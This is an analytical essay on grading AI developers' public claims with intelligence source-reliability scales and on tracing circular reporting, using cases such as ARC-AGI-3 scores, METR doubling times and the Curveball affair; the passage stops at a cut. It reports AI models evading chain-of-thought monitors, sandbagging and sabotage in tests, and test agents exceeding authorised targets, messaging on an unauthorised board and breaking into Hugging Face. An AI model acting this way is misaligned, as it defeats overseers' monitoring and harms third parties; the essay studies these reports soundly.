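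Several people could also grade or read each report separately and pool their answers, since averaging reduces random disagreement. The captains' probabilities for "possibly true" had a standard deviation of 14 points, and the average of four independent readers would have a standard deviation of about 7. Pooling has also made ratings of finished reports against Directive 203 more consistent. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If four officers all copy the number from the letter, their average will be just as wrong as one officer's rating. Copies of a single language model would probably share errors too, so ten ratings from one model could be worth much less than ten from people working separately.

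The experiments described here did not test whether any of these changes leads analysts to more accurate beliefs, and none used language models as graders. Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing the Admiralty grades with systems that describe each combination of source and content in words. One such system, proposed by Icard, classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. An honest source with false content would then have its own description, and readers would not have to work out what A5 means.

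### What the laboratory tasks leave out

Working analysts read the report as well as its grade. Kelly's participants saw no report, and Samet's captains had a one-line scenario with no information about the enemy. The captains therefore had no basis for estimating how likely an attack was before the report arrived, which Bayes' rule requires. They still put the chance of an attack at 14% when the report was graded E5, the worst grade they were shown. That is far too high if the enemy attacks a camp on one day in a hundred, since an E5 report deserves almost no weight, but it may be too low if fighting is already under way nearby. Some of the disagreement among the captains may therefore have come from different assumptions about the war rather than different understandings of the grades.

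In practice, an analyst who receives an A5 can ask the officer who assigned it for an explanation, look up earlier reports, or wait for a new satellite image. Participants in laboratory experiments can't do these things, so the experiments may exaggerate the harm an ambiguous grade does. On the other hand, Samet told his captains to assume in the paired-choice task that the grades were correct, so the results exclude the errors that Baker and his colleagues found when officers assigned grades.

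The people tested may not represent those who rely on the grades most. Of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, Samet excluded 12 because some of their answers were incoherent, which probably makes the rest look more consistent than officers in general. Only 62% of Kelly's analysts said they were familiar with the two scales, and the team notes that experienced analysts are not necessarily expert in using them. Officers who handle agents every day might use the grades better.

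The tasks also had no right answers, so researchers could measure whether people agreed with one another or with themselves, but not whether their beliefs were correct. A stronger test would use old reports that an intelligence service has since confirmed or disproved. Officers would grade the reports from the files available at the time, and researchers would count how many with each grade proved true. This would show how well the grades predict whether a report is true.

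## Grading an AI developer as a source

The Admiralty letters depend mostly on how often a source's past reports proved true. Nobody seems to have published such a count for an AI developer. A grader must therefore rely on the other factors intelligence officers consider: the source's access, competence and motives, and the results of validation. Validation means checking the source itself, for example by asking a human agent questions whose answers the service already knows.

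A developer has better access to its subject than almost any intelligence agent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hold their models' weights, training records and logs of how staff use the models. But a company can look up only what has already happened, such as its model's score on a test. It has to infer whether the model would enable a stranger to build a weapon, partly from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

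A developer's competence also varies with the subject. Developers employ people who are very good at running machine-learning experiments, but judging what someone trying to build a weapon lacks takes different expertise. Few people can accurately judge how much a new tool has sped up their own work.

Motive varies most, and it can differ between claims on the same page. In its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called its new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." Further down, it reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gains if readers believe the first claim and loses if they believe the second, yet a single letter grade for the company would give both the same weight. Grading by topic, as Murstad and O'Connor advise for human sources, would not separate them either, because both are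 about safety. The grade has to depend on the kind of claim and whether it helps the developer.

The table lists suggested initial letter grades for four types of claim. These grades are based only on the developer's access, competence and motive. If anyone compiles a record of how often the developer's past claims proved accurate, grades based on that record should replace them.

| Type of claim | Where the developer's interest lies | What outsiders can check | Starting letter |
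|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A high figure, unless it would trigger safety duties | Often a lot, once the model is public | B |
| Safety | Reassurance | Some, though many tests use versions or questions the public never sees | C, or B for bad news |
| Incidents | Saying little, or saying it late | What victims and investigators recorded | B for what it admits, C for its account of the rest |
| Pace of research | Mixed | Almost nothing without the company's records | C |

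### Two scores on one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, which the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how well AI models learn in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Its results table lists this beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra ran with the company's own harness, the software that presents the games to the model and controls what it remembers between moves.

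ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result.

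OpenAI had already argued for such a change. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. When OpenAI changed both settings to match those in its products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is a fair argument that the official harness understated what Sol could do for customers. ARC Prize accepts that both harnesses answer a reasonable question and now reports scores from both, but it uses the Standard one to compare companies.

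But the July experiment also gave OpenAI good reason to expect that Sol would have scored well above 7.8% under the settings it used for Astra. The launch post's table therefore exaggerates the improvement. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain. The news site TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the comparison with 99.9% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage.

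An officer could give a good grade to the statement that Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The grade would be B1 if OpenAI and ARC Prize each ran the test. If OpenAI was repeating ARC Prize's result, there is only one report, and the letter should rate ARC Prize's reliability. Sol's 7.8% deserves a good grade as well. Placing the two accurate numbers side by side is misleading, but an officer who grades each item separately, as NATO asks, has nowhere to record that.

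### The share of research that Claude leads

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. The most quoted figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

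Anthropic took its evidence from internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks and that companies have no standard method.

The company's interests give little indication of whether the figure is more likely to be too high or too low. A high share may impress investors, and it supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development. But a high share may also attract regulators and suggest that Anthropic is close to a limit in its own safety policy.

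The raters' errors matter more, because so much of the work is just below AL4. Anthropic put more than 90% of its research at AL3 or above, which leaves about 64% at AL3. If the raters wrongly promoted a tenth of the AL3 work to AL4 and made no other errors, the true share would be about 19%. Such errors probably would not explain the whole rise since February. If much of the work was already at AL3 then, the same error rate would have produced a reported share of several percent, but the reported share was less than 1%.

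Readers may also misread the 26% figure. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model was far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. These statements are compatible with the figure. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time that people would have needed to do all the work. If Claude did its part instantly and everyone else worked at the old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. To double the pace, people would have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast.

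METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, has since examined the question of speed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had a high level of access to Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

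The claim that Anthropic's method produced 26% deserves a B3, since the company had the records and little reason to misreport its own calculation. The claim that Claude actually leads about a quarter of the research deserves a C3. No one outside the company has published a measurement of that share, and METR assessed how much AI speeds up the work, which does not confirm Anthropic's figure.

### Why an admission counts for more

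People tend to believe a statement more readily when it harms the speaker. American federal courts, for example, accept some second-hand accounts of self-damaging statements by people who cannot testify, because a reasonable person would have made those statements only if they believed them true. People are less likely to make such a statement when it is false than when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is higher.

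Suppose that when a new model is easier to monitor, its developer announces this 90% of the time. Because the developer can choose among tests, it also makes this announcement 30% of the time when the model is not easier to monitor. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who thought the claim was 30% likely before the announcement should now think it about 56% likely. Now suppose that when a model is harder to monitor, the developer announces this half the time, and that it makes this announcement only 1% of the time when the model is not harder to monitor. The ratio is 50, so a reader who started at 30% should now think the claim about 96% likely.

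On the same assumptions, the developer's silence would be weak evidence that no problem exists. If it admits only half of such problems, its silence lowers the probability of a problem from 30% to about 18%. If it admits 90% of them, its silence lowers the probability to about 4%. Silence is therefore also more reassuring from a developer that regularly publishes bad news.

OpenAI's statement about Astra's reasoning is an admission of this kind. Many current models write out a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control this text better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes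 carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI has described monitoring the chain of thought as a core goal of its research, so it had no obvious reason to invent a decline in the monitoring's effectiveness.

But a company can admit one thing and leave out another. OpenAI's emphasis also differed between documents. In an earlier post, according to Gizmodo, it said vaguely that the new model would come with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. In the system card, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In the safety overview, it listed the decrease fifth among seven points, most of which describe improvements.

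OpenAI's explanation of the decline deserves less weight than the decline itself. The company attributed the decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. According to press reports, Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this alarmed them, mainly because other companies might follow and go further. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI did not mention looped Transformers in its explanation, so readers cannot tell whether the company considered and rejected them as a cause.

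OpenAI also judged that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Both judgments favour the company, so they should get a C, while the decline described in the same paragraphs should get a B.

The number for the decline is harder to choose. Outsiders have not published a comparable measurement, so the decline gets a 3, "possibly true". If the illustrative figures above are roughly right, a reader should consider the decline almost certain. The officer cannot reflect this in the number, because NATO does not allow the source's reasons for speaking to affect it.

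Some statements that sound like admissions also serve as advertising. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy. This was a warning, and it obliged OpenAI to add safeguards that make the released model refuse some legitimate security work, but it also told customers and investors that the model was unusually powerful. Admitting a dangerous capability is therefore less against a developer's interest than admitting a plain failure, and its likelihood ratio should be lower.

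### A weapons threshold that was not reached

In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic made a claim that serves its interest. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, CB-1 concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Anthropic's main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. In particular, Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts, and that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

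Anthropic has excellent access to the test results in this claim and can see where the model failed. Its conclusion that these failures would stop a weapons programme is an inference about people it has never observed. That conclusion also depends on the judgment about Mythos 5.1, so any error there carries over to Opus 5.5. In the June 2026 system card for the still earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

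Anthropic also wrote the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the wording before and after a policy revision. The earlier definition focused on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The later one requires that the model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing its best scientists might meet the old definition and not the new one. Anyone who compares "threshold not reached" across two system cards should first check that the threshold is the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updates to both this threshold and the one for automated AI research.

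Outsiders can do little to test Anthropic's finding on weapons. The public version of Opus 5.5 has extra biological safeguards, so it should refuse many of the relevant questions, and publishing good tests of weapons knowledge could be dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators who tested the model before release. But in the system card's executive summary, Anthropic cites external testing to support its finding on AI research, not the one on weapons.

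A C is a reasonable letter for the source, but the number depends on what counts as an earlier report. If Anthropic's previous system cards count, the new finding agrees with them and could get a 3 or even a 2. If an officer accepts only evidence from outside Anthropic, they have almost nothing to compare the finding with, and a 6 fits better. Two officers with the same file could therefore grade it C2 and C6, which would look very different to a reader.

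### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by acting on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and in August it published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR published a separate investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

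OpenAI admitted its agents were responsible after the victim, Hugging Face, had gone public. That timing makes the admission weaker evidence that OpenAI is candid, because Hugging Face had its own records and a strong reason to look for the culprit, so even a secretive company might have confessed. The admission is no weaker as evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, since a company is very unlikely to accept blame for a break-in somebody else committed. A forced admission should therefore raise the report's credibility grade but do little for the company's letter grade for reliability.

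The parts of the story deserve different grades. Two companies with opposing interests agree that the break-in happened, so an officer could grade that B1. The number of agents is closer to B2. METR's analysis is independent of OpenAI, but the agents ran on OpenAI's systems, so METR presumably worked from OpenAI's records. METR interpreted the agents' behaviour and written reasoning to judge what they were trying to do, and a 3 is enough for that judgement until others have examined the same records.

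OpenAI's statements about what it did next are harder for outsiders to check. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had paused a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. At Astra's launch, it reported results from a new test, based on the incident, that measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI built the test after learning how its agents had misbehaved, so the result is better evidence of whether it fixed that behaviour than of how Astra would behave in a different situation. Both statements are C3 until an outsider checks them.

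### Building a record

To judge a developer's reliability, outsiders would need to compare its past claims with what later proved true, as an intelligence service does using an old agent's file. This works only for dated claims that could turn out to be wrong, which excludes vague ones such as "our most aligned model." Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness qualifies because ARC Prize names the harness, the set of games and the reasoning setting.

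Some of the material for grading a developer already exists, because Anthropic publishes lists of corrections in its system cards. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier description of the training data for ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark. Anthropic had said that it trained only on the public training set, but it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores came from a separate set that it had not trained on. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowers the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, because Anthropic discovered that answers had leaked.

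The record should also include changes in a company's judgments. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "very low" for Claude Opus 5. In its August risk report, the company's overall assessment was "low". A series of upward revisions would suggest that the company's initial assessments are too optimistic, though a single revision does not prove the earlier judgment wrong.

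No study appears to score a developer's past claims systematically. The nearest evidence is scattered, and some of it comes from the developers. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes early internal claims of large gains from AI that did not hold up on closer examination. Claims from employees who use a tool every day may therefore need the same checking as claims from the marketing department.

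A fair count of errors would have to account for which errors companies look for. OpenAI investigated its model's ARC-AGI-3 score because it was surprisingly low, and found a reason to raise it. Companies have less incentive to look for faults in surprisingly high scores, although Anthropic's BrowseComp correction shows that they can. Whoever keeps the record should also divide the errors by the number of claims that somebody checked. Otherwise a developer that publishes its mistakes would look worse than one that hides them, and claims that nobody could test would count as successes.

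Such a record would take years to become useful. If 18 of a developer's 20 checked claims held up, the estimated accuracy rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. Dividing the 20 among four types of claim would leave about five for each, too few to tell a B from a C. Easy claims would also inflate the rate, as they did for the guard at the naval base.

Outside evaluators could check more claims. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the 26%. Their findings would help build a record only if the evaluators could publish them when the company was wrong. METR's agreement partly met this condition because METR could state its main conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted evidence. But Anthropic could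 still decide how much of that evidence others saw.

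## Independent confirmation and circular reporting

An outside evaluator's confirmation of a developer's claim adds most when the evaluator established the fact independently. Two reports are independent if they come from separate routes to the fact, such as different witnesses, instruments or sets of records. Two scientists in the same laboratory therefore produce independent reports if each runs their own experiment. Newspapers that quote the same press release are not independent of each other, however many of them there are. In circular reporting, one original report reaches a reader through several channels and the reader counts it as several reports. An officer should rule this out before giving a report the Admiralty grade 1, "confirmed".

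Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, defines sources as independent when no information passes between them. Suppose several witnesses have sworn one another to secrecy, one of them talks, and the others talk only after an investigator tells them so. The first statement caused the others, but Tucker still counts the witnesses as independent, as long as the investigator revealed nothing of what the first one said.

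Sources who have never met can also agree because they want the same thing. The losing side in a civil war often hopes to draw in a foreign power, so its members are likely to promise that power an easy victory even if they have never spoken to one another. A lack of contact is therefore not enough to make two sources independent, and the reader also needs to ask whether both would have made the claim if it were false.

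### What repetition does to the odds

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One such report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Three independent reports multiply the starting odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, raising them to 27 to 4, or about 87%. If the three are one report heard three times, the repeats have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

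Most real cases lie between these. Suppose such a report appears for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that the second and third reporters each had an even chance of copying the first. If the claim is true, a later reporter agrees with the first 80% of the time, because 50% of the time they copy and 30% of the time they reach the same conclusion by inquiry. If the claim is false, they agree 60% of the time. The ratio for each later report is therefore 80/60, or about 1.33, and the three reports together raise the probability to 57%.

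| Chance that each later reporter copied | Probability after three reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 100% | 43% |

Independence can matter more than reliability. In an example from Tucker, two people each try to recall a seven-digit code and warn that they are only guessing. The chance that they give the same number by coincidence is one in ten million, provided they have not spoken and are not both repeating a familiar number, such as a taxi firm's. Details are strong evidence when separate sources match on them, but not when they come from a single source, because a detailed story can be wrong in more ways than a vague one, although people tend to find it more convincing.

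### Curveball

The main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants was Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who gave German intelligence a very detailed account. German intelligence passed it to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's service for human sources. In its *Case Study* of Iraq, the WMD Commission counted almost 100 reports from him that Defense HUMINT sent out between January 2000 and September 2001.

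The agencies attributed the claim in the 2002 estimate to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, there were three sources, and each had supplied one report. One was an asylum seeker, who withdrew his account in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group, and Defense HUMINT had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. The last described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. In December 2002, a senior CIA official's assistant thought that without Curveball the agencies would have one other human source, "but not much more".

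Nobody had properly validated Curveball by then. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts, who could show only that his story was consistent and technically plausible. The Germans did not give the CIA the access it wanted to question him.

Some of the apparent confirmation led back to Curveball himself. Several allied services met in 2001 and all judged his core reporting reliable, but they were assessing the same man's story. CIA analysts pointed out that other intelligence matched some of the places he described. A CIA operations officer replied that this showed only that he had been there, and added that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA presented as probable weapons plants. From photographs, Curveball identified components like those he had described. His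 story had therefore helped to identify the trailers that seemed to support it. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

Satellite images, an independent source, contradicted Curveball. They showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. Travel records eventually showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident in the programme. The CIA questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later.

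Tucker suggests that if the agencies had traced the testimony about Iraqi weapons, they would probably have found that it converged on political organisations in the West. This does not fit Curveball, since CIA investigators found no link between him and the Iraqi National Congress and suspected that he had lied to win permanent asylum. Tracing his reports would have led to Curveball alone, whom the Americans had barely met.

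### The Niger documents

The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger is a purer case of circular reporting. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports of such a deal. One included what the service said was the verbatim text of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. In October 2002, days after the agencies had finished their estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about the same deal. The reports and the documents would have seemed to come by separate routes, one through a foreign service and the other through the press.

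The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections for the UN, received copies of the journalist's documents and immediately concluded they were forgeries. The signatures were false, and one document dated a meeting Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the foreign service's three reports also rested on the forged documents, and recalled all three in April 2003.

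A little of the evidence came by another route. Reports from 1999 showed that an Iraqi ambassador was arranging a visit to Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told an American envoy that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, but that he knew of no contract. These accounts are much better evidence of Iraqi visits than of a sale. By June 2003, the CIA no longer thought the remaining reports were enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

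The claim also spread inside the government. The State Department's intelligence bureau had warned in October 2002 that the documents might not be authentic. In January 2003, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Security Council and the Defense Secretary's office each asked for information and received answers from different parts of the intelligence community. None of the answers mentioned the doubts. When President Bush told Congress that month that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium, his listeners could not tell whether the British had their own source.

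### How secrecy hides the duplication

Intelligence services protect sources by concealing who they are, which also conceals whether two reports come from the same person. In July 2002, the CIA told senior policymakers that Iraq had mobile plants "according to defectors". The plural was accurate, but Curveball had supplied nearly all the content, and one of the others was the known fabricator. The WMD Commission found that frequent articles on one topic in the President's Daily Brief also seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from one source.

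Secrecy also meant that some people who knew of the doubts did not know how much depended on Curveball. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service told the Commission that he heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the case. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003 without having heard about the doubts. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, traces his claim through the CIA to Curveball, whose information had reached the agency only indirectly.

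A source's reports can stay in use even after an agency discredits him. Defense HUMINT announced that the Iraqi National Congress source was a fabricator but did not attach the notice to his report. To avoid using it, analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which was not always possible from its text. They began using it again in July 2002, and it contributed to both the estimate and Powell's speech. The agencies had no system for recording which finished papers relied on which source. Directive 206's rules on citing sources partly address this problem.

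Similarly, if two newspapers each cite a person familiar with an AI company's plans, readers cannot tell whether the papers have one source or two.

### The four-month doubling time

In 2026, a government institute, a forecasting group and an AI developer all stated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. Their interests differ, but all three were using data from METR, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate data.

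METR gives models software tasks and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives estimates from a suite of 228 tasks. Time horizons doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days since 2019, so a doubling time means little without its starting date.

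Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says task length doubles "roughly every four months." It identifies METR's measure in a footnote but gives no starting date. Its examples run from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 3.2 months. Four months is closer to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They attribute the change to METR's revised trend, METR's results for new models, and their own further analysis of existing data points. The update adds their judgment but no new measurements.

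In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling. For software, it fitted its own curve to METR's data, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. For hacking, it used its own tasks and found a doubling time of 4.7 months, so only the hacking figure comes from measurements separate from METR's.

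Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also studied hacking. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm applied METR's method in a study with ten professional security experts and found that these capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Underlying data | What the estimator added |
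|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 89, 131 or 196 days | METR's | The measurement |
| Anthropic, software | About 4 months | METR's | No analysis that it describes |
| AI Futures Project, software | 4 and 4.5 months | METR's | Two forecasters' judgments |
| AISI, software | 4 to 4.2 months | METR's | A new fit at 80% reliability |
| AISI, hacking | 4.7 months | AISI's | A separate measurement |
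| Lyptus Research, hacking | 5.7 months | Lyptus's study | METR's method in another field |

Any estimate based on METR's data shares its weaknesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If METR overestimated how long people need for the longest tasks, recent models would seem to have improved faster than they did, and all the software figures in the table would be wrong in the same direction.

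The hacking studies are only partly independent of METR's. They used their own evidence about how models compare with security experts, but they tested many of the same models and also measured difficulty by how long tasks take people. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks over the messier ones in real work. If he is right, the hacking studies probably share this bias. Naam relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where, he reports, AI's ability to handle long tasks has grown much more slowly than the charts predict. This is a different source of evidence, but the companies decide what to release.

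Small errors in attribution make it harder to trace a claim to its source. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes the 4.2-month figure to METR, though AISI calculated it. A reader who also saw AISI's figure might think that the two organisations had reached the same number separately. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. MIT Technology Review covered it, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised that coverage. The summary describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was about seven months.

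### One company's count of its own code

In the same article, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Only Anthropic can count this, so a hundred articles repeating the figure would still rely on one source. Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more. The two figures come from the same company and count different things, so they do not independently confirm each other. The higher figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude.

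The count also does not confirm Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research, because both figures come from the company's own records. It does not measure the gain in productivity either. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain.

### When the repeater has checked

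Repetition of a claim is further evidence if the organisation repeating it tested the claim and would have reported a different answer had the test failed. Suppose a first report has raised the probability of a claim from 20% to 43%, and a second organisation then checks it. If the second organisation would confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and raises the probability to 64%. If it would have repeated the claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

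How much a repeat analysis confirms depends on what it checked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons for 26 models with a more flexible statistical method. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also asks METR for data to test whether it gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling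 time. Both studies support or correct METR's calculations, but they cannot show whether METR chose the right tasks.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an outside checker can add even when it relies on the developer's records. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached the point of producing two years of progress in one. METR's best estimate was close to that threshold, which suggests that it was not just repeating the company's view. But if Anthropic's test scores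 were wrong, METR's estimate would probably be wrong too.

### Tracing a claim

Tracing every claim would take too long, but any figure that a decision depends on is worth tracing. For the doubling time, two of the links to METR's data were in footnotes.

1. Write down the exact claim, with its unit, period and conditions. "Task length doubles every four months" also needs a starting date and a success rate.
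2. For each place where the claim appears, open the source its author gives. Continue until you reach the person who made the measurement or saw the event.
3. Compare the number and wording at each step. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong date, suggests copying. Differences in style or detail suggest separate origins, though Tucker warns that a deceiver may add them deliberately.
4. Group the reports that share a witness, a data set or an instrument. If two trails end at unnamed sources, work out the probability twice, once as if they were the same person and once as if they were different people.
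5. Establish what each repeater checked, and whether they would have published a different answer.
6. Multiply the odds once for each group. Use a smaller ratio for any group that is only partly separate from the others.
7. Keep the list. If somebody later withdraws the original report, use it to find and correct every assessment that relied on it.

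## Evidence that fits several hypotheses equally well

Even an accurate, independent report gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another if both were equally likely to produce it. Intelligence analysts use the term diagnosticity for how well evidence separates competing hypotheses, and they can measure it with the likelihood ratio. Evidence has almost no diagnosticity when the ratio is near 1 and a lot when it is far from 1 in either direction, such as 20 or 1/20.

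Diagnosticity depends on which hypotheses an analyst is comparing. Suppose a fever occurs in 90% of patients with one infection, 85% of patients with another, and 1% of healthy people. A fever is 90 times as likely in a patient with the first infection as in a healthy person, so it is strong evidence of illness. But it is only about 1.06 times as likely with the first infection as with the second, so it barely helps a doctor determine which infection the patient has.

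### Heuer's method

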